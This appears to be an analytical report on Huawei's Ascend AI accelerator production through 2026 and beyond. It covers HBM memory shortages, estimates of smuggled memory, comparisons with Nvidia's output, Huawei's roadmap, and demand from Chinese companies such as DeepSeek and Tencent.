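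Even so, the 950PR does not remove the need for HBM. Much of its computing power sits idle during decode, when a model writes its answer, and a large AI service needs fast memory for that stage however many prefill chips it has. Measuring output in H100-equivalents does not account for memory bandwidth, because the 950PR and the 950DT have the same processor dies and count as equal computing power. By Epoch AI's numbers, 950PRs are half of Huawei's accelerators in 2026 but supply only about 31 percent of their combined memory bandwidth.

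Prices suggest the 950PR is scarce too. Reuters' sources said it cost about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 and more than 80,000 in September, a rise of at least a third. The 910C, which does use HBM, rose from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000, or at least 22 percent. If HBM were the only thing in short supply, the 950PR should have risen less. More expensive ordinary memory, too few processor dies, or customers switching to the 950PR could explain its larger rise.

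The 950DT has become much more expensive than Epoch AI assumed. Huawei's indicated price in September was above 250,000 yuan ($37,000), 20 to 50 percent higher than two months earlier. Epoch AI used $20,000 when it calculated that the 950DT and Nvidia's B300 offer the same bandwidth per dollar. With the 950DT at its new price, the B300 offers nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar, if it still costs about $40,000. Foreign buyers who mainly want to run existing models would therefore have less reason to choose Huawei than the earlier comparison implied.

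Huawei's next products will need more HBM. The Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the larger 950DT and three times as much as the smaller one, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian technology report. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's published plans through 2029 that later models will use LPDDR, though Huawei could change its plans if the shortage gets bad enough.

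A different design might get high bandwidth from slower memory. 王 (2026), in *华为定制HBM方案曝光*, reports that Huawei will present a custom HBM at a chip conference in February 2027. It has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, the newest standard generation, and four times as many as HBM3. The bandwidth of a stack is:

bandwidth = number of connections × bits per second on each / 8

A standard HBM3 stack has 1,024 connections, each running at 6.4 billion bits a second, for a total of 819 gigabytes a second. With four times as many connections, Huawei could reach the same bandwidth with each connection running at a quarter of the speed. Wang and colleagues expect custom HBM from Huawei and CXMT to make up for the lower bandwidth of Chinese memory.

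The difficulty with Huawei's design is yield, because it bonds five whole wafers together, copper to copper, before they are cut into stacks. A maker that stacks individual dies can test them first and discard the bad ones, but bonding whole wafers puts good dies on top of bad ones. If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer work, 59 percent of the stacks (0.9⁵) will be good, even with perfect bonding. At the 35 percent die yield that Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT's HBM, only 0.5 percent of the stacks would be good. Spare circuits could rescue some stacks, and the dies may be easier to make than standard HBM dies. According to 王, SK Hynix, which has much better yields, expects to use this kind of bonding in volume only for HBM4E or HBM5. 王 also notes that it is unclear whether Huawei's design is meant for Ascends. The design would still need DRAM wafers, so it could ease the shortage of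 bandwidth without doing much for the shortage of memory.

### How much smuggling could add

Wang and colleagues report that some Chinese companies still obtain foreign HBM3 through third countries. Nobody has published a count of the stacks, so Epoch AI estimates the amount from the monthly revenues of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung chips that analysts suspect of supplying HBM to China. It treats any revenue above their normal level as sales of smuggled HBM, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and assumes Huawei gets 80 percent of the memory. For 2026, it estimates that Huawei gets enough for 80,000 950DTs.

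Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative". Assuming one package in five fails, 80,000 950DTs correspond to about 12 million gigabytes of smuggled memory, or only $180 million of excess revenue. The estimate would count a rise in the distributors' legitimate sales as smuggling and would miss smuggled memory sold by anyone else. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that the two companies' revenues had already returned to normal and that smugglers might be using other sources.

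The estimate depends just as much on the assumed price. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker said that one unit of HBM3E cost several hundred dollars in late 2025 and about $4,000 a year later. If a unit is a 36-gigabyte stack, the later price is about $111 per gigabyte, more than seven times Epoch AI's figure. The distributors presumably charge less than a street broker, but if their prices rose even half as steeply, the same revenue would represent far less memory, and the estimate of 80,000 would be much too high for this channel.

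Huawei nevertheless seems to be counting on foreign memory. According to the same report, it told some customers that the 960DT would mostly use HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, and asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Both Korean companies say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. If the account is accurate, it is strong evidence that HBM limits Huawei's best accelerators, because a company with enough memory would not ask its customers to find it. At the broker's price, the eight 36-gigabyte stacks for one 960DT would cost $32,000, almost as much as a complete 950DT. The price also reflects physical losses, since many stacks crack or warp before they reach an accelerator.

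Even in an extreme scenario for 2028, in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese makers, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's. It would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and roughly $300 billion at the broker's recent price. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, and the global shortage makes it even less likely because Samsung and SK Hynix can sell everything they make to legal buyers.

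Huawei would not need to match Nvidia's output to backfill orders abroad, though. If it smuggled in as much HBM in 2028 as it got from domestic suppliers, it could make about 1 million more H100-equivalents, roughly four times the UAE order. That memory would cost about $4 billion at Epoch AI's price or $30 billion at the broker's, and Huawei would also need enough processor dies to use it.

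## How many accelerators China makes and how much computing power they add

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power, less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will ship that year. Other Chinese designers add perhaps a quarter as much computing power as Huawei. Estimates of how many chips Huawei makes vary widely, but even the highest put it far behind Nvidia. The bigger obstacle to replacing American chips abroad is that more than 40 percent of Huawei's computing power in 2026 depends on foreign memory that is running out.

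### Rival estimates of Huawei's output

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. According to Epoch AI, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026.

| Source | Date | Year covered | Estimate | Unit | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kessler, Commerce Department | June 2025 | 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Ascend chips | Government assessment |
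| Patel and colleagues | Sept. 2025 | 2024 | 507,000 | Packaged chips | Model of dies, memory and yields |
| Patel and colleagues | Sept. 2025 | 2025 | 805,000 | Packaged chips | Same model |
| Patel and colleagues | Sept. 2025 | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | Packaged 910Cs | Same model, Chinese HBM only |
| Bloomberg | Sept. 2025 | 2026 | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies | Packaged chips; dies | Huawei's reported plan |
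| McGuire | Dec. 2025 | 2026 | 1 million (median case), 2 million (high case) | Packaged chips | Extrapolation from public estimates |
| Wall Street Journal | Cited in 2026 | 2026 | 1.5 million | Packaged chips | Huawei's reported expectation |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 2025 | 800,000 | Packaged chips | Model of memory supply |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 2026 | 1.5 million | Packaged chips | Same model |

Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million counts dies, while the Journal's 1.5 million counts packaged accelerators. The 600,000 910Cs would use 1.2 million of Bloomberg's dies, and the remaining 400,000 dies would make at most 200,000 more two-die accelerators. The total of up to 800,000 accelerators is about half the Journal's figure. Either Huawei raised its plans after September 2025 or one of the reports is wrong. The Ascend 950's smaller dies could explain some of the increase, since SMIC gets far more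 of them from each wafer.

Patel and colleagues reject the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 accelerators, arguing that SMIC could make more than a million dies a year with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. That argument shows only that China could make the dies. Huawei's stockpiles of TSMC dies and Korean memory are better evidence, because they were enough for far more than 200,000 accelerators.

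McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for a similarly low figure, 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but he appears to have the wrong year. In the September 2025 report, the forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 is for 2026 and assumes that Huawei has only Chinese HBM.

That assumption also explains why SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 is only a fifth of Epoch AI's. The two nearly agree on how many accelerators Chinese HBM will support, which Epoch AI puts at 240,000. The other 1.26 million accelerators in Epoch AI's forecast use leftover foreign HBM, smuggled HBM or slower memory. Patel and colleagues predicted that Nvidia and AMD would face "effectively 0 competition in China" once the foreign HBM ran out, but they did not expect Huawei to sell many accelerators without HBM.

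Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes by September 2026, according to a company figure reported in TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). That figure provides a check on these estimates. A supernode is a group of accelerators wired together so closely that software can treat them as one machine. If each has the full 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. This fits Epoch AI's figures, which imply about a million 910Cs by the end of 2026, with the rest in ordinary servers or still to be built. If Huawei made 200,000 Ascends a year, it would have had to put nearly every one into a supernode.

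### What Huawei is making in 2026

Epoch AI calculates its total from four supplies of memory. It compares most chips with the H100 by their speed in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The 910C does not natively support FP8, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead, and the 910C's is about 0.79 times the H100's.

| Model | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents each | Total H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
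| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

The total computing power of Huawei's accelerators is growing more slowly than their number. SemiAnalysis's 2025 mix, mostly 910Cs with some half-size 910Bs, equals about 575,000 H100s in computing power. From 2025 to 2026, the number of accelerators nearly doubles while their combined computing power rises by about half, because each 950 is slower at arithmetic than a 910C.

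Epoch AI's total matches the Journal's, but this is weaker support than it seems because both rely on Huawei's plans. The largest item in Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 950PRs, is a reported Huawei plan, and the Journal's figure is what Huawei expects to ship, so both are too high if the company is too optimistic. If Huawei made only half the planned 950PRs, the total would fall to about 690,000 H100-equivalents. The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM are also doubtful because CXMT is starting so late on its newer memory, and without them the total would be about 760,000. With either shortfall, Huawei's output would still be at least 3 percent of Nvidia's, so neither would change the comparison much.

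Huawei's dependence on foreign parts matters more for later years. The 910Cs and the 950DTs with smuggled HBM make up a third of Huawei's accelerators in 2026 but 43 percent of the total computing power. Many of the 910Cs probably also contain the last of the TSMC dies. Once both stockpiles are gone, Huawei must replace 340,000 H100-equivalents a year to keep its output level, which would take about 670,000 950DTs.

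Chinese HBM may not be quite enough for that in 2027. Suppose CXMT's HBM production rises evenly between the year-end figures that Epoch AI uses, the memory still takes five months to reach a finished accelerator, and yields stay constant. Huawei's smaller share of the memory would then be enough for roughly 800,000 of the 96-gigabyte 950DTs, or 400,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than three times what Chinese HBM contributes in 2026, but less than the 461,000 that the 910Cs and the domestic-HBM 950DTs together supply that year. Huawei's total would therefore fall by about 7 percent in 2027 unless yields improve, smuggling grows or Huawei makes more accelerators without HBM.

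### Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the computing power that Chinese designers produce. If that share holds in 2026, the other designers will together produce about 220,000 H100-equivalents, and the Chinese total will be 1.1 million, or just under 5 percent of Nvidia's.

Cambricon's plans suggest that the others' share could be larger. Tom's Hardware reported that the company has a target of 500,000 chips for 2026. If Cambricon accounted for all 220,000 H100 equivalents, each of those chips would equal only 0.44 of an H100, and nothing would be left for Alibaba, Baidu or Biren, a smaller designer of AI chips. Either Huawei's share is below 80 percent or Cambricon will miss its target. A miss is quite possible, since Tom's Hardware also reported a yield of about 20 percent for Cambricon's large chips.

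Recent forecasts for the other companies are mostly about market share. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies are expected to take much more of the Chinese market for AI servers as Nvidia retreats. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese designers to end up with nearly all of it. Market share is a poor measure of output, because if Nvidia stopped selling to China, Chinese companies would have the whole market even if they made no more chips than before.

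The smaller designers also compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory, so some of their growth would limit Huawei's. Huawei's own factories could ease the competition for wafers, but they would not increase the supply of HBM. Patel and colleagues expect the factories to free capacity at SMIC for companies such as Cambricon, whose chips are popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

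### The gap with Nvidia

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. That is about four times as many chips as Huawei, and Nvidia's average chip does 6.6 times as much arithmetic, so Nvidia's total computing power is about 26 times as large. Huawei's total is 3.8 percent of Nvidia's in the central estimate and 6 percent at the upper extreme of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

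Epoch AI's figure falls between McGuire's median case for 2026, about 650,000 H100-equivalents, and his high case, 1.3 million. He expected Huawei's share to fall by 2027, to 1 percent in the median case and 2 percent in the high case, even though Huawei doubles its unit count that year in both cases.

The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth. Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the arithmetic speed of the 950DT but only twice the bandwidth. Chip designers have increased arithmetic speed much faster than bandwidth, so being three or four years behind leaves Huawei further behind in arithmetic speed than in bandwidth.

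Memory bandwidth matters most to buyers who want to run existing AI models. Counting only accelerators with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI puts Huawei's total bandwidth at 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028. The corresponding figures for computing power are about 0.5 percent and about 1 percent. Including Huawei's other accelerators raises its 2026 bandwidth to that of about 1.15 million H100s, or between 5 and 6 percent of Nvidia's.

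Huawei responds that customers buy whole systems, and that its systems waste less of their chips' speed. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley partly agrees. He wrote in a research note, quoted in The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), that the "effective gap is narrowing" through better packaging, networking and software.

Huawei's figures for the improvement vary. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, reports that Huawei's networking lets a 100,000-chip cluster reach 35 percent of its peak speed, up from 20 percent. A Huawei simulation gave a larger gain, a factor of 2.75, for clusters built from 4,096-chip supernodes instead of conventional eight-chip servers, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). The simulation did not compare Huawei's new design with Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

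If every Ascend made in 2026 gained as much as the first figure implies while Nvidia's chips gained nothing, Huawei's share would rise from 3.8 to 6.7 percent. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is most competitive in large systems, but notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge them, such as how much data can cross from one half of a system to the other when every chip is sending at once.

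### Huawei's new roadmap

At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought forward the release of its next generation of accelerators. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) gives the schedule from a year earlier, when Huawei planned the 960 as a single product. The table compares that schedule with the new dates, which 财经网 reported.

| Accelerator | Date announced in September 2025 | Date announced in September 2026 |
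| --- | --- | --- |
| 960DT | Fourth quarter of 2027 (as the 960) | First quarter of 2027 |
| 960PR | Fourth quarter of 2027 (as the 960) | Third quarter of 2027 |
| 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 2028 |
| 980 | None | 2029 |

The 960DT performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to 李, twice as many as the 950DT. That is about as many as one H100 performs. McGuire had expected Huawei to take until the end of 2027 to pass Nvidia's H200, so the new date is an improvement for Huawei's product line.

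But as long as HBM limits production, an earlier switch to the 960DT wouldn't increase total computing power and could reduce it. The 960DT needs three times as much HBM as the smaller 950DT but does only twice as much arithmetic. The memory for 240,000 of those 950DTs would be enough for 80,000 960DTs, which would cut Huawei's output from 121,000 H100-equivalents to 81,000. Those 80,000 chips would fill about twenty of the 4,096-chip supernodes that Huawei announced with the 960. Customers may still prefer the 960DT because large models run better on fewer accelerators with more memory.

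The 960PR could matter more for the number of chips Huawei makes. If it avoids HBM, as the 950PR appears to, the number Huawei can make could depend on supplies of SMIC wafers and ordinary memory. Epoch AI made its forecasts before Huawei announced the split, and it found no sign then that the company planned to use slower memory in later models.

The new dates do not come with more supply. The Straits Times reported on the day of the announcement that Huawei could not meet demand because of limited production capacity and had raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, citing a component shortage. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) describes Huawei as openly admitting that supply cannot keep up.

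### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI's longer forecasts concentrate on accelerators with HBM.

| Scenario | Year | Huawei's H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 121,000 | 0.5% |
| Chinese HBM only | 2028 | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| Ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | 2028 | About 11 million | About 11% |
| Very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 2030 | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

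The first two rows understate what China could make by itself, because they leave out the 950PR. If the 950PR's memory is Chinese, Huawei's 2026 output without foreign HBM is about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2 percent of Nvidia's. Similar accelerators would add to the 2028 figure too.

Huawei's share grows slowly in the forecast because Nvidia's chips are improving while China's memory supply catches up. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic from each gigabyte:

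73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to a factor of 11, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to a factor of 9:

11 × 9 ≈ 100

Huawei's output from Chinese HBM increases about eightfold in two years, and it still gains only half a percentage point on Nvidia.

The second calculation depends on Rubin Ultra, an Nvidia accelerator whose design is not final. Epoch AI assumes it will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but Nvidia is reportedly considering as little as 192. At the same arithmetic speed, a 192-gigabyte version would give Nvidia a third more computing power per gigabyte and widen the gap. Epoch AI finds that through 2028, Nvidia's output stays more than 20 times what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM, even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

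The scenario for 2030 assumes that China will make 2 million memory wafers a month, 30 percent of them for HBM. The total is well above the 1.4 million in some other forecasts, and the HBM portion is 18 times the capacity Epoch AI expects at the end of 2026. The scenario also assumes that the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications, will be eight times as fast as the 950. Even the comparison with Nvidia is generous to Huawei, because it uses Huawei's output in 2030 but Nvidia's in 2028.

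Processor dies could become the limit long before Huawei reached that level. An output of 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents means 3 to 4.5 million 980s. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only 20 percent more transistors into the same area, so most of the eightfold increase in speed would have to come from more silicon. If speed rises in proportion to the number of transistors, each 980 would need about 5,300 square millimeters of silicon. At the yields assumed earlier for the 950, and with one package in five failing, SMIC and its Chinese rivals would have to process between 83,000 and 125,000 wafers a month for Huawei's accelerators alone, compared with a national goal of 100,000 for all advanced chips. Better yields or a more efficient design would reduce the number, but reaching that output would still depend on success in logic as well as in memory.

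Still, 12 million H100-equivalents would be about 50 times the UAE order. Even if Huawei remains far behind Nvidia in 2030, it could have enough accelerators to fill large foreign orders, depending on demand in China by then.

### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to get past SMIC's limits with LogicFolding, which divides a processor's circuits between two or more layers of silicon and bonds the layers together. The transistors stay the same size, but more of them fit above each square millimeter of the package. Some signals also take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the die, which saves time and power.

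Huawei is introducing LogicFolding in a phone chip in 2026. It reports that the chip has 54 percent more transistors per square millimeter than its predecessor, uses 41 percent less power and has a 13 percent higher top clock speed. Huawei measured the power and speed gains at different settings, so a phone cannot have both at once. The company aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend accelerator with LogicFolding, the 990, in 2030.

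An accelerator is much harder to fold than a phone chip. It uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and the heat from one layer has to escape through or around another. Stacking also lowers yield. If 70 percent of phone dies work, both dies will be good in 49 percent of random pairs. Epoch AI calculates a yield of 12 percent for dies of 800 square millimeters, so only about 1 percent of random pairs would work. Huawei could avoid most of that loss by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones. Export controls cover some of the tools that etch and fill the vertical connections through the silicon, but not the bonding machines.

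Chinese companies appear to be buying bonding machines. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding equipment, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Besi's customers also make other products, so the increase is only indirect evidence about Huawei.

Folding would mainly give Huawei more arithmetic in each package and for each gigabyte of HBM, which is where Epoch AI expects it to be falling furthest behind by 2028. It would not give Huawei more silicon, because a two-layer processor uses wafers for both layers. Huawei also hopes to stack memory directly on the processor, where it could connect across the whole surface. Today the connections to HBM run through the edges of the die. Doubling a die's width doubles its edge but quadruples its area, so larger dies gain arithmetic faster than they gain connections.

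Nvidia is likely to stack logic chips before Huawei does. Its Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack logic made on a 1.6-nanometer-class process, for a combined density of more than 500 million transistors per square millimeter. Epoch AI expects a density of about 137 million for Huawei's Ascend 970, due the same year.

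## Demand for Chinese accelerators inside China

Chinese companies want more Ascend chips than Huawei can make. DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of them and may wait more than a year for delivery. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are shifting spending from Nvidia to domestic suppliers that are already short of chips. Huawei still sends a few accelerators abroad, which it says it reserves for customers who cannot get chips elsewhere or who insist on an alternative. The first group includes buyers the US government turns away.

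### The buyers

Huawei expected about $12 billion of revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei based the projection on orders already received from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, Morgan Stanley expected Chinese suppliers to sell a total of about $21 billion of AI chips in China in 2026. Huawei's projected revenue would be 57 percent of that total.

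The $12 billion looks low compared with the production estimates. At the prices Reuters' sources gave for the start of the year, the 950PRs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would alone bring in about $12.4 billion. The 320,000 950DTs would add nearly $12 billion at their September price. Large customers may pay less than the quoted prices, and chips that Huawei installs in its own cloud may not count as sales. Timing probably also contributes to the gap, because Huawei does not expect to supply 950DTs in volume until the end of 2026 or early 2027, so many of those in Epoch AI's 2026 figure may not reach customers until 2027.

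Demand rose sharply in April 2026, when DeepSeek released V4, a language model that it had optimized for Ascend chips. V4 has up to a trillion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheaper to run on chips like the 950PR. Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud businesses offered V4 within hours of its release, and the rush for hardware raised the 950PR's price by about 20 percent. By late August, Huawei had sold out of the 910C in China, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026).

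DeepSeek is now one of Huawei's largest known customers. It plans to put at least 160,000 950DTs in a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). At the September price, the chips would cost at least 40 billion yuan ($5.9 billion), about half of Huawei's projected AI chip revenue for 2026. The News International's *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (2026) says the installation date depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Сизов (2026), in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's report, adds that the order could take more than a year to fill and that DeepSeek would buy more if Huawei had the capacity. For now, DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run models, not to train them.

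Huawei is also deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 accelerators for a customer it has not named. If the cluster uses 950DTs, it and DeepSeek's data center will together need 416,000 of them, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, expects six or seven Chinese labs to train frontier models in the next two years. He considers about 200,000 accelerators a conservative size for a training cluster. If each lab builds one, they will need 1.2 to 1.4 million accelerators. That is slightly more than the roughly 1.12 million 950DTs Huawei might make through 2027, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 for 2026 and the roughly 800,000 that Chinese memory might support in 2027. Huawei sells these clusters, so Liao's estimate is closer to a sales goal than a count of orders. Still, training alone could take all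 the 950DTs Huawei makes in that period.

Some buyers have turned to smaller suppliers. Iluvatar, a Chinese AI chip designer, doubled its shipments to ByteDance this year, to 100,000 chips, and gave ByteDance some chips it had meant to use itself, according to a Reuters report cited in Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). State telecom operators and local-government data centers also buy Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei's cloud business rents them out.

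### How Beijing steers demand

Beijing has increased the demand for Ascends by discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Officials began pushing companies toward domestic suppliers in 2025, after Washington blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The pressure grew in three steps:

- On September 17, 2025, Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips, a date that comes from Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). The Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market.
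- In November 2025, Reuters reported new guidance that data centers with any state funding must use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove their foreign chips or cancel the orders. Regulators would decide case by case about projects further along.
- In 2026, Beijing told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. American rules required Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 to use it only inside China, so the two governments' demands contradicted each other.

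Beijing delivered most of this as private guidance, so outsiders know the wording only from press reports and can't tell how many exceptions officials allow. Nvidia shipped a small number of H200s to China in 2026, which suggests officials allow some exceptions.

The pressure to use Chinese chips may continue even if American chips become easier to buy. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming years, partly because the authorities want domestic suppliers to cover up to 80 percent of demand. Companies that expect such a target have a reason to adapt their software to Huawei's Ascend chips now. DeepSeek made this easier in September 2026 by publishing programming tools that let developers use the same interface on Nvidia and Ascend chips, though engineers still have to tune and test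 each model.

### The December 2026 budget shift

Because of Beijing's guidance, the big internet companies' plans for Nvidia chips depended heavily on data centers abroad. In November 2026, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese renters there. On December 2, Reuters reported, citing four unnamed people, that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers (carried by AsiaOne as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). The companies had not decided how much to move because they did not know how strictly Washington would enforce the new restrictions.

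| Company | Nvidia spending planned for 2027 | Amount it may move | Domestic suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent | At least 30 billion yuan | Up to half; most of it if Tencent loses all access to Nvidia chips | Huawei, its largest; Enflame, which Tencent backs |
| Alibaba | More than Tencent's | Part | T-Head, its own chip unit |
| ByteDance | Unknown | Part | Its own chips, Huawei and Cambricon |

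Half of Tencent's planned spending is at least 15 billion yuan, or $2.2 billion. The next table shows what that would buy at the September prices for Ascends and at Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 for Nvidia's B300.

| Accelerator | Price (yuan) | Number | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B300 | 270,000 | 55,000 | 189,000 |
| 910C | 110,000 | 136,000 | 108,000 |
| 950PR | 80,000 | 188,000 | 95,000 |
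| 950DT | 250,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |

For the same money, the 950DT gives Tencent less than a sixth of the computing power of B300s, and the 950PR gives it half. These figures leave out servers and networking. They also treat the whole budget as purchases, although Tencent planned to rent some of the chips. Renting a chip for a year costs less than buying one, so Tencent could lose more computing power next year than the table shows.

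To make up for 189,000 H100-equivalents, Tencent would need about 375,000 950PRs, half the number Huawei planned to make in 2026. That covers only half of Tencent's budget, and Alibaba's is larger.

Not all of this demand reduces the exportable surplus, which is production plus foreign chips obtained minus domestic use. If Tencent loses 189,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips and finds no replacement, foreign chips obtained and domestic use both fall by 189,000, and the surplus stays the same. If Tencent does find replacements, it gets Ascends that Huawei would otherwise have sold to another buyer, in China or abroad. With the 910C sold out and DeepSeek waiting for its 950DTs, the surplus was already close to zero. The budget shift mainly lengthens the queue for Chinese chips and raises their prices, so Chinese companies give up more with each chip exported.

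The shift could also send Huawei more customers than the companies' current plans suggest. AsiaOne reports that the new American rules make it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC and Samsung, and that TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders. Designers that relied on those factories will either make fewer chips or compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

Cloud companies may respond partly by building less. Three of Reuters' sources expect Chinese cloud providers' total AI investment to slow, and one expects Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on November 19 that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data center capacity. Lower spending would ease the competition for Ascends somewhat. But the companies are cutting back because they cannot get enough good chips, so the cuts are not evidence that Huawei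 will soon have accelerators to spare.

In the longer run, the extra money could pay for factories and software that increase Chinese output. Industry executives and analysts quoted by Reuters say there is no guarantee that the money will close the gap with Nvidia.

### Huawei's statements of September 2026

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told foreign journalists on September 17, 2026 that the company could not meet Chinese demand and that Ascend had passed Nvidia in China. LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026) carries Huawei's own summary of the meeting.

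Xu had an interest in making Huawei's chips sound popular, but other evidence supports the claim of a shortage. Prices rose quickly through September, and Reuters' sources on the internet companies' side said in December that domestic production could not keep up. Xu expects supply to catch up with demand around 2029 worldwide and somewhat later in China, according to a fuller transcript in Wallstreetcn's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*.

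The claim about Nvidia is harder to check, because Xu gave no figures and admitted that Nvidia's share was difficult to measure. He is almost certainly right about sales inside China. Huxiu reports that Nvidia's data center business earned $89 billion in revenue in the quarter ending July 26, and that licensed H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1 percent of it, or under $890 million. Huawei's projection for 2026 averages $3 billion a quarter. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) also reported in June that Huawei and other Chinese companies were overtaking Nvidia in their home market.

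Nvidia could overtake Huawei if the count included the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Tencent and Alibaba together planned to spend at least 60 billion yuan ($8.9 billion) on Nvidia chips and related hardware in 2027. ByteDance's budget could bring the total above the $12 billion that Huawei expected from all its AI chip customers in 2026. Huawei leads inside China, where Beijing has the most control over the market, but its biggest customers still planned to rely heavily on Nvidia elsewhere.

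### Whether strategy can override the shortage

Despite the shortage, Huawei or Beijing may value a first customer in a new country more than another sale to Alibaba. Exporting the chips would make Chinese companies wait longer, but they have few other suppliers.

Xu told the journalists that several countries had "very strong demand" and that Huawei was sending them some chips, though "the volume is quite limited". Bloomberg's sources also said Huawei was trying to export small quantities, even though DeepSeek faced a wait of more than a year.

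When a journalist asked about Malaysia's reported interest in the 910C, Xu said that Huawei gives priority to Chinese customers who urgently need computing power. Abroad, it serves a few customers who cannot get chips or who definitely want another option. An American refusal to sell can leave a country unable to get chips, so Huawei's limited exports may backfill where Washington has been least willing to sell, even if most other foreign buyers get nothing.

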